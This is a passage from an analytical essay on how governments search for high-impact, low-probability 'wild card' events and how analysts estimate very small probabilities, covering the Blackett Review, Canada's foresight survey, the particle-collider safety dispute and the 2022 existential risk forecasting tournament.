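Only Markley's Type I fits the narrow meaning of "wild card", and it assumes that people accept the event as possible. His scheme has no type for events that are both unlikely and hard to believe. Matthew Ridgway's fellow officers saw the attack in his Pearl Harbor war game that way, and people who ridiculed supporters of asteroid defence saw asteroid strikes that way. Such events are probably the hardest to get onto an official list, because a sceptical official can cite their low probability as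 a reason not to investigate them.

Bengston instead classifies wild cards by how easily people could detect them in advance. Events "in plain sight", such as COVID-19, have precedents or clear warning signs, so he recommends monitoring them. He recommends imaginative methods, such as fiction and games, for events "on the horizon", like the attack on Pearl Harbor, and general resilience for those "over the horizon", which nobody could foresee. The advice is sensible, but the classes are hard to apply beforehand because people often discover how visible an event was only after it happens.

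Marcus Barber, an Australian futurist, developed the Reference Impact Grid in the mid-2000s. Its users start with a system's weaknesses, rather than with particular events, and then assess how far different kinds of event could affect it. A hospital's planners, for example, could ask what would happen if it lost its staff, water or electricity for a day, a month or a year, and then what might cause each loss. A pandemic, a radioactive leak or a long strike could each leave it without most of its staff for a month. The planners would learn something useful from studying that loss even if they never thought of the leak.

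The Blackett panel recommended a related technique called reverse stress testing, in which planners find the point where their current measures would begin to fail. Neither approach shows how likely a failure is. Starting from weaknesses can also hide the features specific to an event, as all-hazards planning does.

### What governments have done

In Britain, the Cabinet Office and the Ministry of Defence commissioned the Blackett Review from 13 outside specialists, including statisticians, engineers and insurance experts. Singapore runs a permanent scanning programme. Policy Horizons Canada, the federal government's foresight office, published a survey called *Disruptions on the Horizon* in 2024. The European Commission, whose scientific staff work in its Joint Research Centre, has concentrated on measuring resilience. The US National Intelligence Council, which produces long-range analysis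 for American leaders, publishes *Global Trends* every four years. The table compares these efforts with the National Academies workshop.

| Search | Events listed | How they were scored | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Britain: Blackett Review, 2012 | No list | The panel described several methods, one with nine indicators for each risk | More use of outside experts; no dedicated fund |
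| Singapore: Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning | No fixed list | Analysts' judgement, with shared software | A permanent programme |
| Canada: *Disruptions on the Horizon*, 2024 | 35 | About 500 people rated likelihood, impact and timing | An annual series; no budget for preparations attached |
| European Commission: resilience dashboards, proposed in 2020 | No list | Indicators in four areas | Regular monitoring of resilience |
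| United States: *Global Trends 2030*, 2012 | Eight "black swans" | Descriptions in words | No plan or budget attached |
| United States: National Academies workshop, 2022 | A few separate cases | Each speaker's own methods | No joint plan or budget |

#### Britain

The Blackett panel made eleven recommendations, seven for the whole of government and four for the Cabinet Office. It wanted officials to consult more outside experts, detect early signs of unlikely disasters, learn from near misses and consider risks that could strike together. When Mount Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines in 1991, for instance, rain from a tropical storm soaked the ash on roofs, and the extra weight made more of them collapse.

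The Government Office for Science's *Annual Review 2011-12* reported that the recommendations were already strengthening emergency planning. John Beddington, who as chief scientific adviser had commissioned the review that made them, told the House of Lords committee in December 2020 that the government had adopted some of the recommendations and that bringing in outside experts had been very effective. But he had found the panel's alternative way of classifying risks too complicated to be useful.

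That alternative came from the German sociologist Ortwin Renn, who rates each risk on nine indicators, including how long the damage lasts and whether anyone can reverse it. He then sorts risks into six classes named after figures from Greek mythology. A "Medusa" risk, for example, frightens people although it is unlikely and would do little damage. The extra detail could help a specialist choose between responses, but Beddington preferred the existing matrix, which the public could understand.

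The review also implied that the government should compile a list of high-impact, low-probability events. Beddington said his office had started one "in an ad hoc way" and that he would still welcome something more comprehensive. He thought a look back at the national risk register would show little correlation between the size of the risks and the money spent on them, and he liked the idea of separate funding to correct this.

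Money for foresight was tight while the panel was working. Spending on the government's Foresight programme, including administration, fell from £4.6 million in 2009–10 to £3.6 million in 2011–12, and the programme also had to cover subjects such as food and migration. Mark Walport, Beddington's successor, recalled in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 1 Public Hearing on 21 June 2023* (2023) that the whole office had about 60 or 70 people, only some of whom worked on horizon scanning. He also said that "science advice is only effective if it has a customer". A list of rare events has no obvious customer when each department looks after its own risks.

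Beddington found that he could get ministers' attention by asking how likely they were to get through the next five or ten years without a particular disaster, rather than calling it a one-in-a-hundred-year event. This works well for a flood but could backfire for a wild card, because the answer would almost always be reassuring.

In January 2023, eleven years after the review, a member of the Lords committee was still making the same complaints about short-term thinking and the neglect of unlikely risks (Parallel Parliament, *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate*, 2023).

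#### Canada

Policy Horizons Canada drew its 35 disruptions from published research, interviews, workshops and its own earlier work, according to a government answer to parliament published by openparliament.ca. Unpaid volunteers from inside and outside government judged how likely each disruption was, how much it would affect Canada and when it might happen. They also judged which other disruptions it would make more likely, which is useful because most scoring schemes treat each event separately.

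The survey results show that combining likelihood with impact can drop wild cards from the top of a ranking. In the rankings that Canadian Government Executive reprinted, world war and civil war in the United States were both among the ten disruptions with the highest impact, but neither was in the top ten for likelihood and impact combined. The combined top ten included people being unable to tell what is true, the collapse of healthcare systems and billionaires running the world. All the disruptions on that list might be serious problems for Canada, but several are gradual trends and few are very unlikely.

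The respondents were also not a random sample, and most can't have been experts on all 35 subjects. Their ratings show fairly well what people connected with government in Canada were worried about, but are a weak basis for estimating probabilities. Policy Horizons can advise departments but has no power to make them prepare.

#### Singapore, Europe and the OECD

Singapore developed its Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning programme after the 2003 SARS outbreak. An article in ETHOS described it as a shared platform that could help separate agencies work together. The article counted SARS and the 1997 Asian financial crisis among the country's past wild cards, along with opportunities such as the rise of the internet. It recommended that officials experiment and act before they had complete information, as long as a failure would be tolerable. A permanent programme can keep its information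 current, unlike the one-off study of European transport. But a 2008 article arguing for the programme can't show whether scanning led Singapore to prepare for anything it would otherwise have missed.

The European Commission's dashboards track how well countries could cope with shocks, using social and economic, geopolitical, environmental and digital indicators. They don't name particular disasters, so they have the same gaps as other general resilience measures.

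The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, compares how its members manage risk. Its adviser Nestor Alfonzo Santamaria told the National Academies workshop that countries typically choose a set of illustrative scenarios and score their likelihood and impact. Switzerland groups risks by the monetary value of the damage. Denmark has a team called the Pandora Cell, which meets experts during a crisis to work out how it could get worse and gives crisis managers three to five specific problems to watch for. This list avoids two common weaknesses of wild-card searches because it is short and goes straight to people who can use it. The team can't help with preparations that take years, because it starts work only after a crisis has begun.

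#### The United States

The eight "black swans" in *Global Trends 2030* included a severe pandemic, a solar storm, the collapse of the euro or the European Union, and nuclear war or a major cyberattack. Two others, a democratic China and a reformed Iran, could have been good news. Intelligence analysts don't set budgets for hospitals or power companies, so other people would have had to use the list to prepare.

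The National Academies workshop was more useful for detail than for ranking risks. Jeffrey Love of the US Geological Survey explained that a solar storm drives much stronger currents through power grids in some places than in others, depending on the rock below. His team had survey data for about two-thirds of the contiguous United States. He said that grid operators often add generating capacity and prepare to reroute electricity during a storm, but had no plans to switch the grid off.

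Planning for solar storms has gone further than planning for most wild cards, and has produced hazard maps, a government working group and operating procedures. It probably helped that officials had recently seen a smaller version of the event, which they haven't for most wild cards. In March 1989 a storm collapsed Quebec's entire power system and did between 3 and 6 billion Canadian dollars of damage in Canada.

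### Whether the lists work

Few researchers have tested any of these methods. Silva (2013), in *Wild Cards*, found 71 articles on the subject and classified 65% of them as theoretical. Kohler (2021), in *Strategic Foresight*, a report for the Swiss civil protection authorities, says that many qualitative methods, including scenario planning, remain difficult to assess systematically. By contrast, researchers can check weather forecasts every day and have measured how much the forecasts have improved.

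The simplest way to check a list of wild cards is to wait and see which events happen. *Global Trends 2030* listed a severe pandemic, and one began seven years after the report came out. But other experts had been predicting one for years, so including it took little foresight. Some of the other entries were too vague to check. For example, reasonable people could disagree about whether American disengagement from the world has happened.

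A long list will also score hits by chance. If each of 35 unrelated events had a 10% chance of happening within a decade, at least one would happen in

1 − 0.9³⁵ ≈ 97.5%

of decades, and the average number of hits would be 3.5. Even eight events with a 5% chance each would produce at least one hit about a third of the time. The compilers could point to their successes in either case, whether or not their method was any good. With genuinely rare events the opposite problem arises. A list of 35 events that each had a 1 in 1,000 chance per year would probably have no hits after a decade, even if the compilers had chosen perfectly.

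A fair test of a wild-card list would fix the wording and deadline for each event in advance and assign it a probability. It would also compare the list with one compiled with little effort, perhaps from old newspapers, and count the major shocks that both missed. Suppose five major shocks occur over twenty years. Officials using a list of 100 events that includes all five would have to consider twenty events for each one that happened. With a list of ten that includes two of the shocks, they would consider only five for each, but three shocks would be missing. The better choice depends on how much attention officials can spare and how much damage the missed shocks did.

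Looking back at warning signs is even less reliable. In experiments in the 1970s, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who knew how a historical episode had ended thought that ending had been more predictable than people who didn't know. Historians of Pearl Harbor have the same difficulty. American officers had information that could have suggested an attack, but it was mixed in with thousands of other reports, and nobody had yet picked out the important ones. In the earlier example, an investigator working backwards from the outcome would find the eight real signals much more easily than analysts who had 508 alarms to check.

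In a 2006 article, *Was It a Wild Card or Just Our Blindness to Gradual Change?*, Elina Hiltunen distinguishes sudden events from slow changes that people fail to notice until the results surprise them. House prices and risky lending had been growing for years before the 2008 financial crisis, which often appears on lists of past wild cards. Anyone who wants to prevent a similar crisis should monitor debt levels, which takes steady work but no great imagination. A sudden event may have no warning signs to monitor. Calling a gradual change a wild card can also excuse the people who should have noticed it.

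Some futurists reject judging wild cards by how many come true. The Strategist's *Wildcard scenarios* (2026), from an Australian defence and security think tank, argues that the purpose is to test an organisation's decisions against extreme situations, whether or not they happen. Its examples include a solar flare that wipes out satellite communications and a quantum computer that breaks ordinary encryption. A company that rehearsed either might discover that it has no way to contact its staff, which would be useful to know for many emergencies.

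This is a reasonable defence, but it only changes what needs testing. If the lists are for rehearsal, organisations that use them should cope better with shocks than similar organisations that don't, and there is little evidence either way. The article itself gives a discouraging example. It says planners had foreseen before 2022 that another land war in Europe was possible, but strategic reviews still didn't provide enough resources to respond to the invasion of Ukraine. It blames decision-makers, not the scenario. That may be fair, but a search that never influences a decision is of little use, however good its scenarios are.

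### AI tools in scanning

Artificial intelligence could help most with finding and reading sources. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases* (Miles, Wakimoto and colleagues, 2025) covers what it could do at each stage of a search for new disease threats. Software can find sources, turn news reports and social media posts into usable data, and alert people to unusual patterns. Miles and colleagues expect it to help less with deciding what to look for, because that depends on an organisation's goals and values. They want people to check its output for errors and invented material.

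Their paper reviews possible uses of AI and doesn't measure how accurately it finds threats. It includes one small trial from 2024, in which they asked Microsoft's Copilot chatbot what types of weak signal could give early warning of an outbreak. Copilot suggested fever-related visits to emergency departments, social media trends, and unusual animal behaviour. When they asked about signs that a disease would spread beyond its first outbreak, they got almost the same answer. AI systems have improved so much since then that the trial is weak evidence of what they could do now.

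Finding a signal isn't enough if people can't tell how serious it is. On 30 December 2019, HealthMap, an older automated service that scans news for outbreaks, picked up reports of unexplained pneumonia in the Chinese city of Wuhan and rated the alert's seriousness at three out of five. These were the first public signs of the worst pandemic in a century, but the score gave nobody a strong reason to treat them differently from many other alerts.

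Faster reading could even make the false-alarm problem worse. If software let the analysts in the earlier example read a hundred times as many reports, with the same error rates and the same share of real signals, they would have about 50,000 false alarms to check each year. To keep the number at 500, the software would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.05%.

Testing an AI system on past disasters is also difficult. Text written after 2020 describes COVID-19, so a model trained on it would have an even greater advantage of hindsight than a historian in picking out the warning signs from 2019. Researchers could use a model whose training data ended before the event, but it would be older and usually weaker than the one they wanted to assess. Otherwise they would have to record a current model's warnings and wait, which could take centuries for very rare events.

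## How to estimate probabilities too small to observe

Planners can't wait centuries to learn how often a very rare event happens, so they estimate its probability from records of past events where they can. If the records are too short, they use scientific arguments about what is possible, and if the science is weak, they rely on people's judgement.

### What a quiet record can rule out

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, a little over eighty years ago. That record rules out less than one might expect. If an event has a chance *p* of happening each year, and one year doesn't affect the next, the chance of *n* years without it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly reject any value of *p* that would give such a long quiet spell less than a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives

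p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eighty quiet years therefore rule out only rates above 3/80, or roughly 4% a year.

The estimates for nuclear war mentioned earlier, from 0.3% to 3% a year, all fall below that limit. The record fits the lower estimates better. The chance of eighty years without a nuclear war is 79% at a rate of 0.3% a year and 9% at a rate of 3%, which is still too high to rule out the 3% estimate.

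Planners would need 300,000 years without the catastrophe to rule out every rate above 1 in 100,000 a year, the cut-off in the 2019 British assessment. That is about as long as our species has existed. The limit is the highest rate that the record can't rule out, so it shouldn't be read as an estimate of the risk. For example, eighty years without an alien landing gives a limit of about 4% a year, but that is no reason to think aliens have a 4% chance of landing next year.

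### Longer records and fitted curves

Geologists can extend the record by thousands of years, because eruptions leave ash and sulphur in ice and floods leave layers of sediment. But even a long record may contain few large events. If an ice core covering 5,500 years shows ten magnitude-7 eruptions, the average is one every 550 years, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 1 in 300 to 1 in 1,150 a year, because chance strongly affects such a small count. Researchers can also miss the faint traces of old eruptions, which would make the count too low.

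A long record is useful only if conditions have stayed much the same. Volcanoes probably behave as they did 5,000 years ago. Diseases spread differently now that people fly, and even the longest record contains nothing about a technology invented last year.

When researchers have no record of an event as large as the one they are worried about, they can fit a curve to smaller events and extend it. The estimate depends heavily on which curve they choose. This table gives the yearly chance that a storm surge on an imaginary coast reaches a given height, according to two curves statisticians often use.

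| Height of surge | Power law | Exponential |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 metre | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 metres | 1 in 40 | 1 in 40 |
| 5 metres | 1 in 250 | 1 in 2,560 |
| 10 metres | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2.6 million |

The curves give the same estimates for surges of one and two metres, but at ten metres their estimates differ by a factor of more than 2,600. An eighty-year record would contain about eight surges of at least one metre, two of them at least two metres, which is far too few to show which curve is right.

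*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) suggests checking whether a method for estimating the chance of a rare disaster also predicts the right number of smaller, more common ones. This would expose a badly wrong method, but a method can pass and still be wrong about the rare disaster. Physics can sometimes help by limiting how large an event can get, but experts can set that limit too low, as they did for the Japanese fault that caused the 2011 earthquake.

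### Near misses and missing disasters

Near misses provide more data than disasters because they happen more often. If a country's dams came close to failing four times in forty years, and each incident had a 1 in 50 chance of becoming a disaster, the yearly chance of a disaster would be

4/40 × 1/50 = 0.2%.

Engineers can count the incidents, but the 1 in 50 is usually a judgement. They might try to calculate it from the safeguards that remained. If three safeguards each fail one time in a hundred, independently of each other, all three will fail together one time in a million. But if there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a power cut disables all three at that moment, the true figure is about a hundred times higher. Investigating a near miss can reveal a shared weakness like this, and finding it may be more useful than estimating the probability.

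All these methods are subject to survivorship bias because they count past events, and people can count only the disasters that left someone to count them. A study of banks that are open today would underestimate how often banks fail. Similarly, if an asteroid had wiped out humanity's ancestors a million years ago, no geologists would exist to find the crater. We therefore can't infer much about how often large asteroids hit from the absence of such a crater.

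The physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom applied this idea to the whole planet in 2005. Suppose two universes each started with a thousand inhabited planets. One has safe natural laws, while in the other some natural process has destroyed 99% of the planets. People on the surviving planets in both universes would find that their own planet had never been destroyed, so they would need other evidence to work out which universe they were in.

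Tegmark and Bostrom used the age of the Earth to estimate how often planets are destroyed. If something often destroyed planets, most surviving observers would live on planets that formed early, because intelligent life would seldom have had time to appear on planets that formed late. Earth formed fairly late, which suggests such destruction is rare. Ord and colleagues point out that this argument relies on a complicated model of when planets formed, so it could also be wrong.

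### When the argument itself could be wrong

Scientists sometimes argue from theory that an event is extremely unlikely. Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues argue that readers shouldn't accept this number as the probability, because it holds only if the report's argument is sound.

Let X be the catastrophe and A the argument being sound. The catastrophe must happen either with a sound argument or with an unsound one, so

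P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).

The chance that two things are both true is the chance of one multiplied by the chance of the other given the first. Writing "given" as a vertical bar, this becomes

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

The report's one in a billion is only P(X|A). Suppose that the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if it is. Then

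P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001,

or about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. The answer would hardly change if the report had declared the catastrophe impossible. For a risk that the report put at 10%, on the other hand, the same doubts would make almost no difference.

An estimate of 1 in 1,000 is probably too low for the chance that a safety report has a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate, from a statistical analysis of medical journals, that editors would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Physics may have fewer errors than medicine, but nobody has measured the error rate for safety reports.

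Ord and colleagues recommend judging separately whether a report's theory, model and calculations are adequate. Calculation errors are common even when lives depend on the answer. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, and NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because two pieces of software used different units. In a model failure, scientists understand the theory but leave something out when they apply it. The designers of an American hydrogen bomb tested in 1954 expected an explosion of four to eight megatons. It reached fifteen because they had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The theory itself was inadequate when Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody then knew about radioactivity, which heats the planet.

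One objection is that a mistake could just as easily have made the estimate too high. That is true for most estimates, but an estimate of one in a billion can fall by at most one in a billion, while it could rise by far more. Another objection is that the reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that, without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end it, so the two risks cancel out. They also accept that their own argument might be wrong. If there were a 90% chance that it was wrong, and the report's figure were then correct, the overall probability would still be about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

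The weakest part of the formula is P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues say that people usually have very little idea what value to use. Most mistakes in a safety report wouldn't make the catastrophe at all likely, and if this chance were also one in a billion, the total would stay at one in a billion. The formula is therefore more useful for showing that a tiny estimate is unreliable than for producing a better one.

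A second argument can reduce the problem. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. But two arguments that use the same theory or data can fail together, as the dam's safeguards could.

### The particle-collider dispute

Before the first atomic bomb test, scientists at Los Alamos checked whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and found convincing physical reasons why it couldn't. In a 1959 magazine interview, the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said he would have stopped the test if the chance of global catastrophe had exceeded three in a million, and that calculations had put it slightly lower. The Los Alamos study contained no such figure. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, later suggested that Compton had made the figure up and that it was far too high.

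The question came up again in 1999, before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. Some people feared that it could produce a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert the matter around it until it had consumed the Earth. Theory gave good reasons to think this impossible, but two groups of physicists also looked for evidence that depended less on theory. The Moon has survived 4.5 billion years of similar collisions caused by cosmic rays.

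Brookhaven's review group used the Moon's survival to put upper limits on the chance of catastrophe over the collider's ten-year life. Its final limits ranged from 2 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000, depending on how pessimistic its assumptions were. The other group, from the European laboratory CERN, used observations of exploding stars and reached a main limit of 2 in 100 million. It concluded that the collider would be safe to run for 500 million years.

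The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, objected to how both groups had interpreted their results. A limit of 2 in 100 million per decade would allow about a 63% chance of destroying the Earth over 500 million years. More importantly, a limit on a probability means little without the size of the loss. With six billion people alive at the time, the CERN group's limit allowed for

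0.00000002 × 6 billion = 120 expected deaths.

The Brookhaven group's most cautious limit allowed for 60,000 expected deaths. Kent thought nobody would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people.

Kent also compared the limits with British rules for nuclear waste, which aim to keep the yearly chance of killing a handful of people below one in a million. Applying the same standard to the whole population would require a yearly risk far below one in a million billion (10¹⁵). Counting future generations would make the requirement about ten million times stricter. These figures depend on debatable assumptions, especially the last, for which Kent supposed that humanity might survive for another billion years.

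Alvaro de Rujula, who led the CERN panel, responded that it was "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population. The Brookhaven group had described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism, it removed such descriptions, tightened its calculations by a factor of ten and declined to say what limit would be acceptable. Its members still considered the theoretical arguments sufficient. Kent didn't dispute those arguments, and stressed that the true risk could be zero because the groups had calculated limits rather than estimates.

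Others objected that Kent had ignored the benefits of research, or that his standard would stop all scientific progress. He partly accepted the point about benefits, but replied that benefits could only justify a risk, not make it negligible. Some people at the laboratories suggested accepting any risk smaller than that of an asteroid wiping out humanity, roughly one in a billion a year. Kent saw no reason why an unavoidable natural danger should justify adding an avoidable one.

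In a note added in 2015, he explained that even the Brookhaven group's limits were too low. The group had assumed a rate at which cosmic rays would have produced an average of one dangerous strangelet on the Moon during its lifetime, but at that rate the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving. The usual 95% confidence requires an average of three, the same 3 as in 3/n, so each limit should be about three times higher.

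Five years after the collider started running, Tegmark and Bostrom found that neither group had allowed for survivorship bias, a further gap in the argument. After correcting for it, they put the risk from colliders at less than one in a trillion a year. Ord and colleagues cite this as proof that an important safety argument can contain a serious flaw that experts miss. In this case, the flaw did not change the conclusion. Both points matter because the formula includes the chance of a flaw and the chance that the flaw hides a real danger.

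CERN faced similar fears that its Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano responded with three arguments, each needed only if the ones before it failed. They argued first that tiny black holes would evaporate. Their second argument was that any that didn't evaporate would probably keep an electric charge, so cosmic rays would already have trapped similar ones inside the Earth. Their third was that black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues praised this approach but still wanted more work before the collider started. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths, and the case had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no argument for so low a figure.

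The collider began high-energy collisions in 2010 without incident. By the 3/n rule, sixteen years without a catastrophe rule out only risks above about 19% a year, and a catastrophe would have left nobody to record it. The evidence from cosmic rays and dense stars is much stronger. But no safety report could show that a risk was below Kent's 1 in 10¹⁵, because the people writing it would first have to show that they were less likely than that to hide a real danger.

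### Asking experts and forecasters

Many wild cards have neither a historical record nor a strong theory behind them, so planners have to ask experts. Structured expert elicitation works in rounds, like the Delphi method, but asks each expert for a best estimate and a range, and has the experts explain their differences before revising their answers. Some organisers use the mathematician Roger Cooke's method, in which they add questions whose answers they already know and give more weight to the experts who do well on them.

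These test questions can show whether an expert's ranges are too narrow, but not whether the expert can tell 1 in 10,000 from 1 in a million. To be 95% confident that events an expert calls "1 in 10,000" are that rare, someone would need to check about 30,000 of them and find that none had happened.

*Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* describes evidence that people tend to overestimate the probability of rare events and avoid answers close to 0% or 100%. This is partly because an estimate of a probability near zero has much more room to be too high than too low. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, adds that people who would normally ignore a very unlikely event give it too much weight once someone asks about it. Eliciting a forecast requires asking about the event, so the answers may well be too high.

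Betting markets have a similar problem. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found that prices in political prediction markets are often too high for unlikely outcomes. The same bias appeared in sports markets more than a month before the result. If the paper's estimated correction for those markets held for very unlikely outcomes, a price implying a 2% chance would mean a real chance of only about 0.1%. A market on the end of civilisation would be even less reliable, because nobody could collect the winnings.

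The way organisers combine the experts' answers can matter more than the answers. If nine experts say one in a million and the tenth says 1%, the average is about 1 in 1,000, but the median (the middle answer) is one in a million. Using the median stops one eccentric expert from deciding the result, but it also ignores the tenth expert even if only that expert has noticed a real danger.

#### The 2022 tournament

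The largest attempt to estimate such risks was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the US-based Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It recruited 80 experts on particular dangers and 89 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in short-term forecasting contests. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with fellow experts or fellow superforecasters, and finally debated them in mixed groups. The organisers offered prizes for accurate forecasts about 2024 and 2030, and for persuading others.

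The medians come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity, and extinction meant that fewer than about 5,000 people were left. The yearly figures assume a constant risk until 2100.

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 9% |
| The same, per year | 1 in 350 | 1 in 830 |
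| Extinction by 2100 | 6% | 1% |
| The same, per year | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 7,800 |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that experts thought extinction six times as likely as superforecasters did. The two groups disagreed most about artificial intelligence and least about nuclear war. Neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of debate.

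People who gave high estimates for one danger tended to give high estimates for the others. This suggests their answers partly reflected a general outlook, not just knowledge of each subject. The choice of experts probably also affected the results. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on extinction risks. About half the experts dropped out before the end.

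The wording of a question can matter more than who answers it. The institute also surveyed the public, and a reader of its announcement pointed out that people who were asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave extinction estimates about a million times lower than people who were asked for percentages. An employee replied that the size of the effect had surprised the researchers, but that the wording probably affected the tournament's participants less. That seems likely, since they were more used to probabilities or had already thought about the subject. But nobody had tested it, and a much smaller effect could still change an estimate tenfold.

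#### What the results so far can show

By 2025, the organisers knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, all of them about the short term. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and far more accurate than educated members of the public. Both groups expected green hydrogen to be cheaper than it was, and AI to progress more slowly than it did. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened that July.

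Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy considerably, but individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. Predicting "no change" works well on such questions almost every year, and it would also have worked well for anyone ignoring wild cards.

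A common scoring rule penalises the square of the difference between a forecast and the result, on a scale from 0 to 1. If an event has a true chance of 1 in 1,000, someone who says 0% scores a millionth of a point worse, on average, than someone who says 0.1%. Contests that use this rule therefore give people almost no reason to think carefully about tiny probabilities.

The institute also found no meaningful link between forecasters' accuracy on the short-term questions and their views on long-term risks, including extinction. The results therefore can't show whether the experts' 6% or the superforecasters' 1% is closer to the truth.

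In 2023 the institute announced research on very small probabilities. Morris proposed testing whether top forecasters estimate them consistently, and whether their estimates are correct in simulated worlds where the researchers know the true probabilities. People might also find it easier to make comparisons, such as judging whether an event is more or less likely than being struck by lightning. Two years later the institute still listed better methods for low-probability forecasts as future work, so planners have little evidence that anyone can reliably tell a 0.001% risk from a 0.000001% one.

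### Pricing imagined catastrophes

People asked about a vague danger, such as "an attack on a city", may each imagine something different. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose asking about detailed stories instead in *Dark Speculation*. They wrote the proposal for frontier AI (the most advanced systems) because many harms it might cause have never happened and some have never been imagined. They also want to counter what Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, people's tendency to assume that the worst event so far is the worst possible.

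Carpenter and colleagues propose a method modelled on an exercise that the US Treasury runs for terrorism insurance. In one version, the Treasury asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, at 11 a.m. on a particular Tuesday, with a light wind from the south-west. Under the proposal, one team would write scenarios like this, and a separate group of underwriters, the people who price insurance, would estimate how often each event would happen and how much it would cost. An agency would add the results to its estimates for events that have already happened, publish them and order another scenario.

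If λ is the yearly rate of an imagined event and ξ its average cost, its expected annual loss is λ × ξ. An analyst who waits for events to happen might still think of this one, with probability π. Such an analyst will underestimate the expected annual loss by an average of

(1 − π) × λ × ξ.

For example, suppose underwriters estimate that a story has a 1 in 2,000 chance of happening each year and would cost £40 billion. Its expected annual loss is then £20 million. If the other analyst had a 30% chance of thinking of it, the average shortfall would be 70% of that, or £14 million a year. The agency should keep ordering stories as long as the next one is worth more than it costs to write and price.

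The writers and underwriters work separately so that a story isn't rated as more likely because it is frightening. The writers can invent something terrible, and the underwriters, who have no stake in the story, can decide that it will almost never happen. A detailed story can also show where someone could have prevented the disaster, which might be useful even if the estimated probability is wrong.

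Carpenter and colleagues report no trial of the full process. Their formula measures the other analyst's error against the underwriters' estimate, not against the truth, so it can't show that the underwriters are right. Carpenter and colleagues allow for mistakes in the estimated losses but assume that these average to zero. That assumption fails if underwriters overestimate rare events, as people generally do.

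The Treasury's exercise also only partly supports the idea. The Treasury mainly asks insurers how much a bombing would cost, which they can work out from buildings and wages, rather than how likely it is. An explosion at that exact corner and minute has almost no chance of happening, so to price the scenario, underwriters would have to decide how many similar bombings it represents. Two underwriters could easily choose different numbers.

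Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. Writers may keep inventing variations on events they already know about, and attackers could learn from published stories. The model also treats disasters as independent, although one successful attack often leads to others. A trial could at least test whether separate groups of underwriters give similar prices to the same story.

### Tiny and middling starting points

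People in the tournament may have disagreed partly because they had different priors, the probabilities they started from before looking at the evidence for a new danger. One person might start from one in a million, thinking that such fears almost never come true, while another might start from 10%, thinking that nobody knows. Suppose they then agree that the evidence is a hundred times more likely if the danger is real than if it isn't. Under Bayes' rule, each person's odds are multiplied by 100, so the first ends at about 1 in 10,000 and the second at about 92%, and they could still disagree about what to do.

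There are good reasons to start with a low estimate. People have predicted the end of the world many times and have always been wrong, although survivorship bias weakens that evidence. Many catastrophe scenarios also require several things to go wrong. If a scenario has six steps, each with a 10% chance once the previous ones have happened, its overall chance is one in a million. A middling prior also can't apply to every danger that someone thinks of, because if fifty dangers each had a 10% chance per century, a century without a catastrophe would be extremely rare.

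But a prior of one in a million is also a strong claim. Using it for a new technology implies that only about one in a million comparable technologies would prove dangerous, and nobody has a record of that many. Laplace's rule of succession, a familiar way to express ignorance, starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely. After eighty years without an event, it gives a 1 in 82 chance of one in the next year. That is far too high for an alien landing, so treating all rates as equally likely isn't neutral either.

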